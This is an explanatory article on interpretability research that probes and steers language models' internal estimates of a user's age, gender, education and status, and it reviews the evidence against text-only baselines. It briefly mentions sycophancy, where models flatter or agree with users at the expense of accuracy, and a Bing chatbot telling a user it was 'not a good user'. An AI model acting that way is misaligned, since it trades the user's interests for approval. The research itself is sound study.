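# Probing language models' internal representations of the user they are talking to

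## What a user model is and how activations are read

A person's messages to a language model reveal a good deal about them, such as their likely age, education, mood and opinion on the topic. A *user model* is what the language model has inferred about the person, as represented in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the conversation. Researchers try to read these inferences from the activations instead of asking the model, because its description of its own workings may be incomplete or wrong. This research is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It is relevant to privacy, bias and whether a chatbot helps its users or only pleases them.

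In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave ChatGPT the request "Suggest 5 simple projects for ece", taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and changed only the user's stored name. The abbreviation can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. For Anthony, 95% of the answers listed engineering projects. For Ashley, the answers split 48% to 52% between the two fields. A name can affect the answer here because the request is ambiguous, and most requests are less so. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that names led to harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to around 1% in some domains on older models.

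At least two mechanisms could produce the Ashley result. The model might infer that the user is a woman and answer accordingly. Or the name might make education words more likely because the two often occur together in the training text, without the model estimating anything about the user. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, describe the first mechanism as a causal chain from text to inferred background to answer. In their example, "What color is a football?", the American spelling suggests an American user and hence the answer "brown". The ideal test would be to change the inferred background directly and observe the effect on the answer, but they judged that interpretability methods at the time could not find it inside the model. They instead reworded questions in another group's style while keeping the meaning fixed. This can show that style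 affects the answer, but testing whether it does so through an estimate of the user requires looking inside the model.

### From words to activations

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, and a second step transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. This vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the *residual stream*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it as the model's main communication channel. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it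 to the text and repeats the process.

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes while processing text. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token, so a 500-token conversation produces about 65 million numbers in the residual stream alone. Researchers therefore have to choose which activations to read. The last token is a natural choice because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activations can draw on the whole conversation.

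### Probes and steering

None of those 4,096 numbers comes with a label such as "age". A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from them. In its usual, linear form it computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy model with three numbers per token and a probe for "the user is over 40". Let h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.6. Then w·h = 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 = 1.6, adding b gives 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73. The probe puts the chance that the user is over 40 at 73%.

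To fit the probe, the researcher collects conversations with known labels, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the labels, leaving the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on conversations not used in the fitting. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who used such classifiers to measure how much information each layer of a network makes available in linear form. When a linear probe fails, the network may still store the information in a form that no single weighted sum can pick out. In one example from the survey, a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may never use the information it finds in the activations.

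*Steering* addresses that second problem. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs,

h' = h + αv

and watches whether the answers change. Here v is a direction and α sets how hard to push. In the toy model, let v equal the probe's weights and let α = −2. Then h' = (−1.5, −2.0, 0.4), the weighted sum including b falls to −2.78, and the probe's output drops from 0.73 to about 0.06. That drop proves nothing, because the arithmetic guarantees it. The experiment lies in what the model does next: if it starts recommending starter jobs in place of pension plans, the direction plays some part in how it treats the user.

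*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) combined a mathematical analysis with experiments on concepts such as joy and depression, and found that the concept's presence in the output rises with α along an S-shaped curve. A very small α has little effect, and a very large one overwhelms the information the conversation had put into the vector. The effect of a given α also depends on the layer, because the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer. An addition that is large relative to the stream in an early layer may be small near the end.

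### Attribute, cue, belief and behaviour

Suppose Ruth is 67, takes an evening class and types like her grandchildren. She writes, "chem test tmrw lol, explain sp3 hybridisation". Her *true attribute* is an age of 67. The *cues in the text*, her spelling and the test, point to a school pupil of about 16. The model also takes account of the topic, which is common in first-year university courses, so its activations encode an estimate of a student aged about 20. This estimate is the *model's belief*, a term that doesn't imply consciousness. The model's *behaviour* is to give Ruth an explanation suited to a 35-year-old laboratory technician, because the company that runs the chatbot has instructed it to address every user as a working professional.

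Each of these ages requires a different method of measurement. A survey would record 67. A classifier that sees only Ruth's words would probably guess 16. The style of the answer suggests 35. A probe is supposed to find 20, but whether it does depends on its labels. If the researcher fitted it to ages from a survey, its estimate will be as close to 67 as the activations allow, regardless of how old the model takes Ruth to be. A researcher could also ask the model how old it takes her to be. The reply would give a *revealed belief*, meaning what the model's own answers show it takes the user to be, right or wrong.

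Studies of behaviour often fail to separate these things, and the results can mislead. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled the user's race or gender through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. The right advice never depended on either trait. If the models were responding to a belief about race, different cues for the same race should have shifted the answers in the same way. But the shifts for one racial group under different kinds of cue correlated at only about 0.66, while the shifts for Black and White users under the same kind of cue correlated at about 0.98. The kind of cue therefore affected the shifts more than the race it signalled. Tonneau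 and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to cues that signal the group only weakly to the model, and partly to other features of the cues' wording.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) gives a small example of the same mismatch. Models answered questions about a former politician more bluntly, mentioning the politician's prison term, when the questions were in African American English or Singlish than when users said they were Black or Singaporean. An answer that changes with a cue is therefore weak evidence that the model has placed the user in a group.

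### The dashboard proposal

According to *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), the idea of showing people what a chatbot has inferred about them began when the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT what to wear to a formal work event. She was trying it out in Portuguese, her native language. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms, a change that would not have been visible in English.

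*The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) proposes that chatbots have a dashboard, much as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. During a conversation, it would display the network's model of itself, or "System Model", and its model of the person using it, or "User Model". The User Model might include age and location, which matter for medical or legal advice, and any judgement of the user, such as when a Bing chatbot told someone "You have not been a good user". The paper also mentions *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

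Their argument rested on the hypothesis that networks trained only to continue sequences still form interpretable representations of the world behind those sequences. They had some evidence for this, such as a network that had formed a representation of the Othello board after training only on game transcripts. But they had no evidence that models represent the user, and they called the proposal "tentative and untested". They also conceded that word statistics alone could explain the switch from suit to dress. In *Dashboards for AI* (2025), Viégas and Wattenberg could point to other researchers' success in controlling model outputs through internal representations, and to a working prototype from their own laboratory, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024).

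### Early evidence that models infer traits

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how much language models could infer about a writer when asked. It gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. The best model reached about 85% accuracy with a single guess. In one example, a writer complained about a junction where "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 named Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. The researchers produced the correct answers by carefully reading the profiles themselves, so the accuracy figure measures how often the models agreed with careful human readers, who may have been wrong about the writers.

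The 2024 post *Language Models Model Us* came closer to the true attributes because it used what members of a dating site had entered about themselves. From about 300 words of profile essay, GPT-3.5 identified the writer's gender correctly 86% of the time, against 50% for a baseline based only on the make-up of the population. It scored 79% on education, against 56% for the baseline, and 82% on ethnicity, against 60%. On sexual orientation it scored only 67%, well below the baseline's 93%, and its mistakes overall were far from random.

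Current models can identify some writers by name. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference that had never been made public, and it named the reviewer in 55% of cases. This ability depends on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 could not identify who wrote any of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. Most users have published little, so for them the relevant ability is still inference from cues.

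In all three studies, researchers asked the model who the writer was. A model that can infer a user's education when asked may not do so while answering a question about tax.

### Why training rewards a model of the user

There are reasons to expect that a language model will often form a model of its user. It first learns to predict the next token of existing texts, and a good guess about the author helps because, for example, a doctor and a frightened patient would continue the sentence "The scan showed" differently. Developers then have people score or compare the model's answers, and use these ratings to shift its *policy* (the trained model seen as a rule that maps situations to actions) towards answers that score well.

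Training on user ratings rewards a policy for telling users apart when they prefer different answers, even if nobody intends it. Suppose that half the users are experts, who rate a terse answer 9 and a long one 5, and half are beginners, who rate the terse answer 3 and the long one 8. A policy that cannot tell them apart does best by always writing at length, which averages 6.5, while one that gives each group the answer it prefers averages 8.5. The effect is weaker when a small staff of annotators scores every answer by one fixed standard. The post on dating profiles conjectures that such training also gives the current user a special role inside the model, distinct from that of authors in general.

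If people give higher marks to answers that agree with them, training also rewards a policy for inferring their opinions.

### Approval and welfare

*Approval* is the user's favourable reaction to an answer, such as a high rating, thanks or continued use. *Welfare* is how well things go for the user, including effects that the user does not notice or would not reward. Jin and colleagues make a similar contrast in their case studies. They count user satisfaction as the benefit when a model adapts to British or American usage, but they judge adaptation to a student's social background by the educational outcome and consider it harmful. A student who gets easier material because their wording suggests a humble background may still be content with it.

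A user's approval and welfare usually favour the same answer, so a model's answers alone seldom show which of the two it acts on. Suppose a user presents a weak business plan, plainly hopes for praise and means to put all their savings into it. The model's activations might encode an estimate of what the user wants to hear, an estimate of what will happen to the savings, or both. Finding both would not show that the model acts on the user's welfare, since it could represent the user's interests and still base its answer only on expected approval. A test would need cases in which approval and welfare favour different answers, and evidence of which estimate affects the answer.

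## Probes trained on labelled conversations

Researchers need a way to read a model's estimates of the user before they can test which ones affect its answers. Many studies follow a method from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, a 2024 paper from Viégas and Wattenberg's laboratory at Harvard. The team studied Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model whose weights anyone can download, which lets researchers record its activations. The team trained probes for four user attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

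### Role-played users

Few collections of real chats record who the users were, so they lack the labels needed to train a probe. The Harvard team instead told language models what kind of person to portray, such as an older adult or someone of low socioeconomic status, and had them generate a conversation of several turns between that person and a chatbot. The assigned description became the label. The labels covered four age groups (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), three levels each of education and socioeconomic status, and two genders. The team tried a non-binary category but dropped it, partly because the generated conversations confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

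To check the labels, GPT-4 then judged from the text which group each user belonged to. A conversation can pass only if its text reveals the attribute, so the labels are dependable, but the users are easier to classify than most real ones. A real older adult who asks for a pasta recipe may write nothing that reveals their age, whereas a model playing an older adult has been told to act like one.

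### Reading the attribute

To read a user's age, the team appended "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and took the activations at the last token. At that token the model is about to predict a word describing the user's age, so the activations should combine information about age from the whole conversation.

The probes were linear and *one-versus-rest*, with a separate probe for each category. For age, one probe separated children from everyone else, another separated adolescents from everyone else, and so on. If the four probes give 0.02 for child, 0.10 for adolescent, 0.81 for adult and 0.30 for older adult, the prediction is "adult", the category with the highest score. The scores need not add up to 1, because each probe makes its own yes-or-no classification.

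On role-played conversations held out from training, the best probes were right 98% of the time on age, 97% on socioeconomic status, 96% on education and 94% on gender. With groups of equal size, random guessing would be right 25% of the time on age and 50% on gender.

The appended sentence prompts the model to infer the user's age, which it might not do while answering a question about pasta. A high score at that token therefore shows only that the model can infer the age when prompted. The team's second set of probes, trained for steering, did not use the appended sentence.

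### Steering with control probes

The team also used probe weights to steer the model. For this, they trained separate *control probes* on the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model begins its reply. These were slightly less accurate as classifiers than the original probes, at 91% to 96%, but their weights changed the model's answers more reliably.

The test used 30 questions for each attribute, chosen because the answers might depend on it. The model answered each question while the researchers steered it towards different groups, and GPT-4 judged which answer suited which group. Depending on the attribute, steering with control probes succeeded on 28 to 30 questions (93% to 100%), and steering with reading probes succeeded on 24 to 28 (80% to 93%). The gap on any single attribute could be chance, but the control probes' worst result equalled the reading probes'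 best. Success means that GPT-4 could tell the answers apart, so an answer full of stereotypes about older people would easily pass.

The direction a probe learns can classify users accurately but be useless for steering the model. Suppose two numbers in the activations both rise whenever the user is wealthy, but the model uses only the first when it writes its answer. A probe that puts all its weight on the second number will classify users perfectly, but adding the probe's weights to the activations won't change the answer. This can happen because training only fits the probe to the labels and doesn't favour the numbers that the model uses.

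Steering changed some answers in ways that matter to a user. When a user asked about flights to Hawaii and the researchers steered the model towards low socioeconomic status, it left out more expensive flights, although the user had not asked for cheap ones. A user who saw only this answer would not know that anything was missing. When the researchers steered the model towards high status with increasing strength, it recommended increasingly expensive New York apartments and cars.

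### The dashboard with real users

The team built the probes into a chat interface called TalkTuner. A panel beside the conversation showed the probes' confidence in each category, updated after every turn. Users could also fix an attribute to steer the model, then ask for the answer again. For instance, after a user set the gender to male, the chatbot recommended more masculine clothes.

Nineteen people tried it. The readings became more accurate as the conversations went on, and after six turns they were right about the participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, well below the 94% to 98% on role-played users. The 78% is a rough figure, since 19 people and three attributes make only 57 judgements. It also depends on the make-up of the group, since a probe that always output "adult" would have done well on age if nearly all the participants were adults.

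Eight participants said they were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that the model was so accurate, and seven said the dashboard made the system more transparent. Eleven enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it in future. Participants' trust in the chatbot depended on whether its model of them was accurate. Some used the controls to look for stereotypes and found that the chatbot gave shorter and less detailed answers to women than to men, which often lowered these participants' trust. Some also pointed out that a person with little money could feel uncomfortable having to set their own status to "low".

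Participants could tell whether the displayed age or gender was correct. To find out whether the chatbot had used either in its answer, they had to change the setting and compare the answers.

### Other models and real authors

In 2025 the same laboratory extended the work to several other open models. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues again trained linear probes on role-played conversations, then tested them on Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender. Without further training, the probes identified gender correctly 89.5% of the time. This is the best evidence that such probes detect more than the habits of a role-playing model, though its strength depends on the proportion of men in the sample and on how plainly the comments revealed gender. GPT-3.5 had reached a similar 86% on dating profiles just by reading the text.

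The main addition was a form of *causal mediation analysis*, which tests whether a cause produces its effect through an intermediate step. Here the cause is a cue in the user's messages, the effect is a change in the answer, and the proposed intermediate step is the user representation. Chen and colleagues measured the two parts of this chain separately. They first checked that users with different attributes produced different probe readings. Then they edited the activations along the probe's direction while the model answered 120 requests, and found the same effects on the answers as when they stated the user's attribute in the text.

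This is stronger than the 2024 steering test because it compares the edit with something a user might really write. But even if cues change the representation and the representation can change the answers, most of a cue's effect on an answer may not pass through the representation. To rule that out, a researcher would have to keep the cue in the text, hold the representation fixed and see whether the effect disappears.

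The team also removed single words from the users' messages and recorded how much the probe's prediction changed, which gives a rough measure of how much each word contributes.

### Changing one cue at a time

*What gives you away*, a 2026 post, describes a more systematic version of this experiment. The experimenter took 48 neutral messages on everyday topics such as travel, cooking and tech support, and changed one feature at a time, for example by adding an emoji, removing the punctuation or asking for the "cheapest" option. This produced 520 pairs of messages. The experimenter then applied probes modelled on the 2024 ones to Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, as it processed both messages in each pair.

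The post measures movement in *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probe's probability. For a linear probe, this is w·h + b, the input to the sigmoid. Log-odds are better than probabilities for comparing cues because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so the same change in log-odds can shift a probability of 0.50 a lot and one of 0.99 hardly at all.

The post's most puzzling result came from its gender probe, which gave a neutral message a 0.94 probability of coming from a man. Adding "as a dad of three" raised this to 0.996, while adding "as a mum of three" lowered it only to 0.50.

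| Message | Probability of "male" | Odds, male to female | Log-odds | Change from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.94 | 15.7 to 1 | 2.75 | |
| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 | 249 to 1 | 5.52 | +2.77 |
| "As a mum of three" | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.00 | −2.75 |

"Dad" and "mum" are equally strong cues in log-odds. "Dad" multiplies the odds of "male" by about 16, and "mum" divides them by about 16. "Dad" raises the probability of "male" by only 0.056, while "mum" lowers it by 0.44, because the probe already strongly favours "male" for the neutral message. This default also explains why the probe doesn't clearly predict "female" after "mum", even though it responds to the cue. If the neutral message had a probability of 0.50, the same cues would produce 0.94 and 0.06.

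Readers of the post asked whether this male default came from the model or only from the probe. The probe's training data had equal numbers of men and women, so the default can't be due to an imbalance between the sexes in that data. But the training conversations were role-played over several turns, each was meant to convey a gender, and the probe has no category for "unknown". It could well lean one way on a neutral one-line message, which is very different from those conversations. When the experimenter asked the model for the user's gender after a neutral message, it answered "male" 78% of the time, compared with 85% for the probe in a similar check. So the model probably has a male default of its own, which the probe may exaggerate.

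The default also affects how to read the post's other results. Adding one emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Since nearly every message was classified as male before the change, few could change in the other direction. Similarly, luxury terms such as "five-star" changed the predicted socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, and budget terms in only 1 of 16. Luxury terms might be stronger cues, or neutral messages might equally start closer to the boundary on that side. Counts of changed predictions cannot distinguish the two explanations.

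Relative to random edits, emojis affected the gender estimate more than any other change, including stating one's gender outright. Complex grammar was the strongest stylistic cue to education and raised the estimate. Writing in lower case, dropping punctuation and making typos tended to lower it. British spelling and writing contractions out in full had almost no effect on any attribute.

In these small models, the probe's direction seems to mix the user's gender with the gender of people the user mentions. The probe rated "My husband and I" as more likely to be from a man (0.97) than "My wife and I" (0.95). Mentioning a brother, a sister or a gendered name also moved its estimate towards that person's gender, although it classified "I have a husband" as from a woman.

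To see where a cue takes effect, the experimenter used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For the pairs of messages with the largest effects, the experimenter patched one message's activations into the other at the tokens they shared, one layer at a time. The difference between the two messages was concentrated at the edited words in early layers, then spread to the rest of the message and reached the last token, where the probe reads it. For emojis and explicit self-descriptions, this spread was half complete at about layer 16 of 28.

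The experimenter then retrained the probes on three other models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and repeated all 520 comparisons. The pattern of which cues moved which attributes correlated at 0.88 to 0.92 with the original, though the size of the effects varied a good deal. The models may have learned the same associations. The similarity could also come from the probes' training data, because the probes in all four models followed the 2024 recipe and would share any quirks of its role-played users. For example, if ChatGPT used more emojis when playing women, every probe would learn to associate emojis with women.

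The post includes one test of behaviour. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji changed the probe's reading from 0.88 male to 0.90 female, and the answer shifted towards anxiety and reassurance. When the experimenter kept the emoji but steered the model back towards "male", the shift disappeared. The mediation analysis lacked this kind of test, but this is a single, atypical example. The emoji moved the log-odds by about 4.2, nearly seven times the average for emojis. The steering also went far beyond the original reading, to 0.998 male, or about three times the original log-odds. Steering that strong might have changed the answer regardless of the emoji's effect.

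### When the user changes mid-conversation

People share accounts and devices, so a user model may have to change quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tested this with age, also in Llama-3.2-3B. The study trained probes on the Harvard team's 600 role-played age conversations, using the same appended sentence. It then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write conversations with five user messages each, the first two from a member of one age group and the last three from a member of another. In 48 of these conversations, the first user announced the change. For instance, one child said it was bedtime and his mother was taking over. In another 48, the new user began writing without any announcement.

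When a change of user was announced, the probe switched to the new age group almost at once. Without an announcement, it took up to two turns on average, depending on the group, except for adolescents, where it switched immediately in every conversation. This may be because the probe classifies a mixture of childish and adult text as adolescent, which would make it correct early whenever the new user is an adolescent, even if adolescents are no easier to recognise. In one of the conversations examined in detail, an adult took over from a child without notice, and the probe still predicted "adolescent" well after the change.

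It is also unclear whether the probe detected a new person or only a new topic. In one unannounced switch, the conversation jumped from a teddy bear called Captain Patches to a memo about project deadlines. A probe that followed only the topic of the latest message would have switched just as fast.

The study also asked the model directly which age group the user belonged to. It answered "child" for the great majority of the 600 conversations, although the probes could separate the groups with up to 95% accuracy. It did no better when it had to respond with a code word for the right group. Steering towards the correct age improved both results, which the study takes as a sign that steering can "unlock" knowledge the model already has. A simpler explanation is that steering towards "adult" may make the model more likely to say "adult" whoever the user is. Steering towards a wrong age would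 help to settle this. If the model then named the wrong age just as readily, steering would be supplying the answer rather than unlocking knowledge.

Steering had small effects on ordinary answers. When steered towards "child" and asked for tips on managing money, the model still recommended paying off high-interest debt first.

A user model that follows the topic would adapt well to a new user but go wrong when the same person changes the subject. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested the second case. Its simulated users began with either a neutral greeting or a stated attribute, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", and then came six rounds of questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions and included a "no information" category for users who had said nothing about themselves.

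When the later questions were neutral, the probes could mostly still identify the attribute the user had stated. The probes for Llama-3.1-8B stayed above 90% accuracy to the end, while those for OLMo-2-7B fell to 67% on age. Stereotypical questions had a much larger effect. Among users who had said nothing about themselves, the probe for Gemma-2-9B classified 98.8% as Asian after questions on stereotypically Asian topics, against 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When users who had said they were white asked about things associated with another group, Gemma's probe predicted that group more often than white.

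These probes were trained only on introductions, so they could not have learned from their labels to associate miso soup with being Asian. The association must come from the model's activations. When users asked directly about their own demographics, however, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect requests sometimes revealed more. When a user who had asked stereotypically Asian questions requested a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama described Korean street food and K-pop.

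### What the labels leave open

Neplenbroek and colleagues designed their introductions to avoid a weakness in the 2024 data. A language model told to play a woman or a wealthy person conveys the attribute largely through stereotypes, so a probe trained on its conversations may learn those stereotypes and would then mislabel real users who don't fit them. Training on plain statements avoids this problem, but Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that probes trained on explicit cues transferred poorly to natural conversations. Measured against the model's own beliefs about the user, the probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar cues but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations.

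Training on real users is harder still. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two large collections of real conversations whose participants had reported their own demographics. They never split a participant's conversations between the training and test data, so a probe could not succeed by recognising participants from its training data. They measured macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each group and then averages over the groups, so a probe gains little by always choosing the largest group. The best probes scored around 40 out of 100 when distinguishing all the groups, and around 70 with two groups of equal size, where guessing would score about 50.

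A probe trained on what people report about themselves can get low scores like these either because the model has not worked out who the user is or because it has formed a definite but wrong impression. The participants were also often discussing set topics or controversial issues, and may have revealed less about themselves than the Reddit authors did. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a far more capable model, to guess the demographics from one of the collections, it did better than always choosing the largest group on only two of seven attributes. This suggests that much of the information was hard to find in the conversations.

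A probe's score on role-played users doesn't show what the probe has learned. A model told to play a 67-year-old mentions retirement and grandchildren. The label is "older adult", the words suggest an older adult, and the model being probed presumably takes the user for one. A probe that had learned any one of the three would score equally well. With a user like Ruth, the 67-year-old who writes like a schoolgirl, the probe's output would show whether it tracks her true age, her wording or the model's belief.

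An accuracy of 98% on such conversations shows that the user's age group can be decoded from the activations. But the model computes its activations from the words, so the activations might carry traces of words like "retirement" without containing any estimate of the user's age. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier given only the wording comes close to the 2024 accuracies.

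## What the words alone already reveal

The *text baseline* is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the words of a conversation. If a probe does no better than this on the same conversations, its accuracy is no evidence that the model has inferred anything about the user.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg turns this objection into a measurement and applies it to the Harvard team's probes.

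### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg places each probe score between two reference points. The *floor* is how well one can predict the target from a restricted set of information, which the researcher chooses to suit the question. The *ceiling* is how well one can predict it from everything the model received. The gap between them is the *headroom*, the range in which a probe can show that the model did more than pass on the restricted information.

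For a numerical target T, restricted information O and full information I, the definitions are

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is how much the target varies from case to case, and E[Var(T | O)] is how much it still varies, on average, for someone who knows O. The floor is therefore the share of the variation that O accounts for. For categories such as age groups, Garg uses accuracy instead. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

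U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg's probes of a model of gene activity scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and both ceilings were 0.97, so the probes recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%. The first probe scored much higher mainly because its target was easier to predict without the model.

Headroom can disappear in two ways. If users' wording gives their age away, the floor rises to the ceiling. If their messages reveal almost nothing about their age, the ceiling falls to the floor, and even a perfect reader would score badly. A low probe score on real users may therefore reflect uninformative conversations. Garg showed this with small models trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. When the studies became noisier, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82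 to 0.47. The share of headroom recovered hardly changed (78% before, 82% after), so the score fell because the data were less informative, not because the model's representation was worse.

### The user-attribute probes reanalysed

To set a baseline for predicting user attributes, Garg trained classifiers without a language model, using the frequencies of words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters in the role-played conversations that the Harvard team had released. A linear classifier worked best for every attribute.

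| Attribute | Words alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four reading probes score within the text baseline's interval. The control probes, which the Harvard team trained for steering, all score below the baseline, although the differences for gender and socioeconomic status could be due to chance.

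Gender leaves the most room for a probe to do better. Garg could not estimate the ceiling here and set it to 1, or perfect accuracy, which gives

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

The reading probe seems to recover about a quarter of the headroom (0.27 with Garg's unrounded figures), but U would be 0.45 if the true floor were 0.89, at the lower end of its interval, and zero if it were 0.94. The two-point lead amounts to about ten of the 480 conversations in the Harvard team's test set. For the control probe, the same calculation gives −0.01 / 0.08, or about −0.13. Because such small differences change U so much, Garg relies on the direct comparison of accuracies.

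The user's messages alone gave floors between 0.91 and 0.98, almost the same as the full conversations, so the cues came from what the user wrote. This is unsurprising, since the prompt for the gender conversations included the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

When GPT-4 judged the users' ages, it agreed with the assigned age group in only 88% of conversations, whereas the word-count classifier reached 98%. Most of GPT-4's disagreements were between neighbouring groups, such as child and adolescent. A classifier or probe trained on these conversations can learn where the role-playing models place the boundary between such groups, which may have little to do with how real thirteen-year-olds write.

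Garg also trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy was 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, which Garg takes as evidence that part of the cue is the writing model's style. A classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached 0.93 for age and 0.97 for socioeconomic status, so the change of writer lowered accuracy by five and seven points. For gender it reached only 0.77, so the evidence there is thin, and gender seems to be harder to classify in those conversations whichever model wrote the training data.

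If a probe handled such a change better than a word-count classifier, that would be stronger evidence that it detects something beyond wording. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than a probe on other test sets. Chen and colleagues' gender probes reached 89.5% accuracy on Reddit comments, which needs to be compared with the accuracy of a word-count classifier trained on the same role-played users and tested on the same comments.

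Some well-known probes pass Garg's test. One example comes from the Othello network that Viégas and Wattenberg cited when they proposed a dashboard. A classifier that used who had placed each disc, but didn't account for later flips, got 80% of squares right. A linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" scored only 74%, but a linear probe for "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, scored 99% against a floor of 81%. Probes for whether a statement is true also pass. After training on comparisons of numbers, they reached 97% on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a classifier given only the wording was at chance.

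### The argument from depth

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* reports that its probes generally became more accurate in later layers, and takes this as a sign that they were "not simply picking up information from the raw conversation text".

That argument fails because the words are not equally available to the probe at every layer. The team appended the same sentence to every conversation, so the last token is always "is", and the vector that enters the first layer at that token is the same whether the user is a child or a pensioner. A probe on that vector could only guess. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens. In a three-token example in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), attention at the last position takes an average of the three positions, weighted 30.9%, 44.0% and 25.1%. Probe accuracy therefore has to rise over the first layers, even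 if attention only collects words.

Collecting words is also enough to imitate a word-count classifier. Suppose attention simply averages the vectors e₁ to eₙ of the n words in a conversation. A linear probe with weights w then computes

w·(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n = (w·e₁ + … + w·eₙ)/n

This method gives each word a fixed score and averages the scores, as a linear classifier on word frequencies does. A trained model does much more than average words, but rising accuracy alone cannot show that the extra processing concerns the user.

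A fairer test would compare the model with an untrained one, since probes do surprisingly well even on networks with random weights, as Voita and Titov (2020) note in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports such a comparison for BERT, an older language model. Researchers kept BERT's word vectors, randomised the weights of its layers 100 times, and compared probes on the trained and randomised versions layer by layer. If accuracy on user attributes rose much more across layers in Llama-2-Chat than in randomised copies, the rise would at least reflect something the model had learned.

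### Whether a probe should have to beat the text

A defender of the probes could call the comparison unfair, because everything in the activations comes from the text. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that, under a mild assumption, a model's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence itself. Processing the text cannot add information, so in this strict sense no probe could beat the text. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that researchers instead study how easy the information is to extract.

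*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with an encrypted document. The encrypted and plain copies contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain one. Decryption makes the information usable, and a language model does the same when it turns words into a form from which a simple classifier can read a property. The information that matters is therefore *usable* information, meaning what a particular kind of predictor, such as a linear one, can extract.

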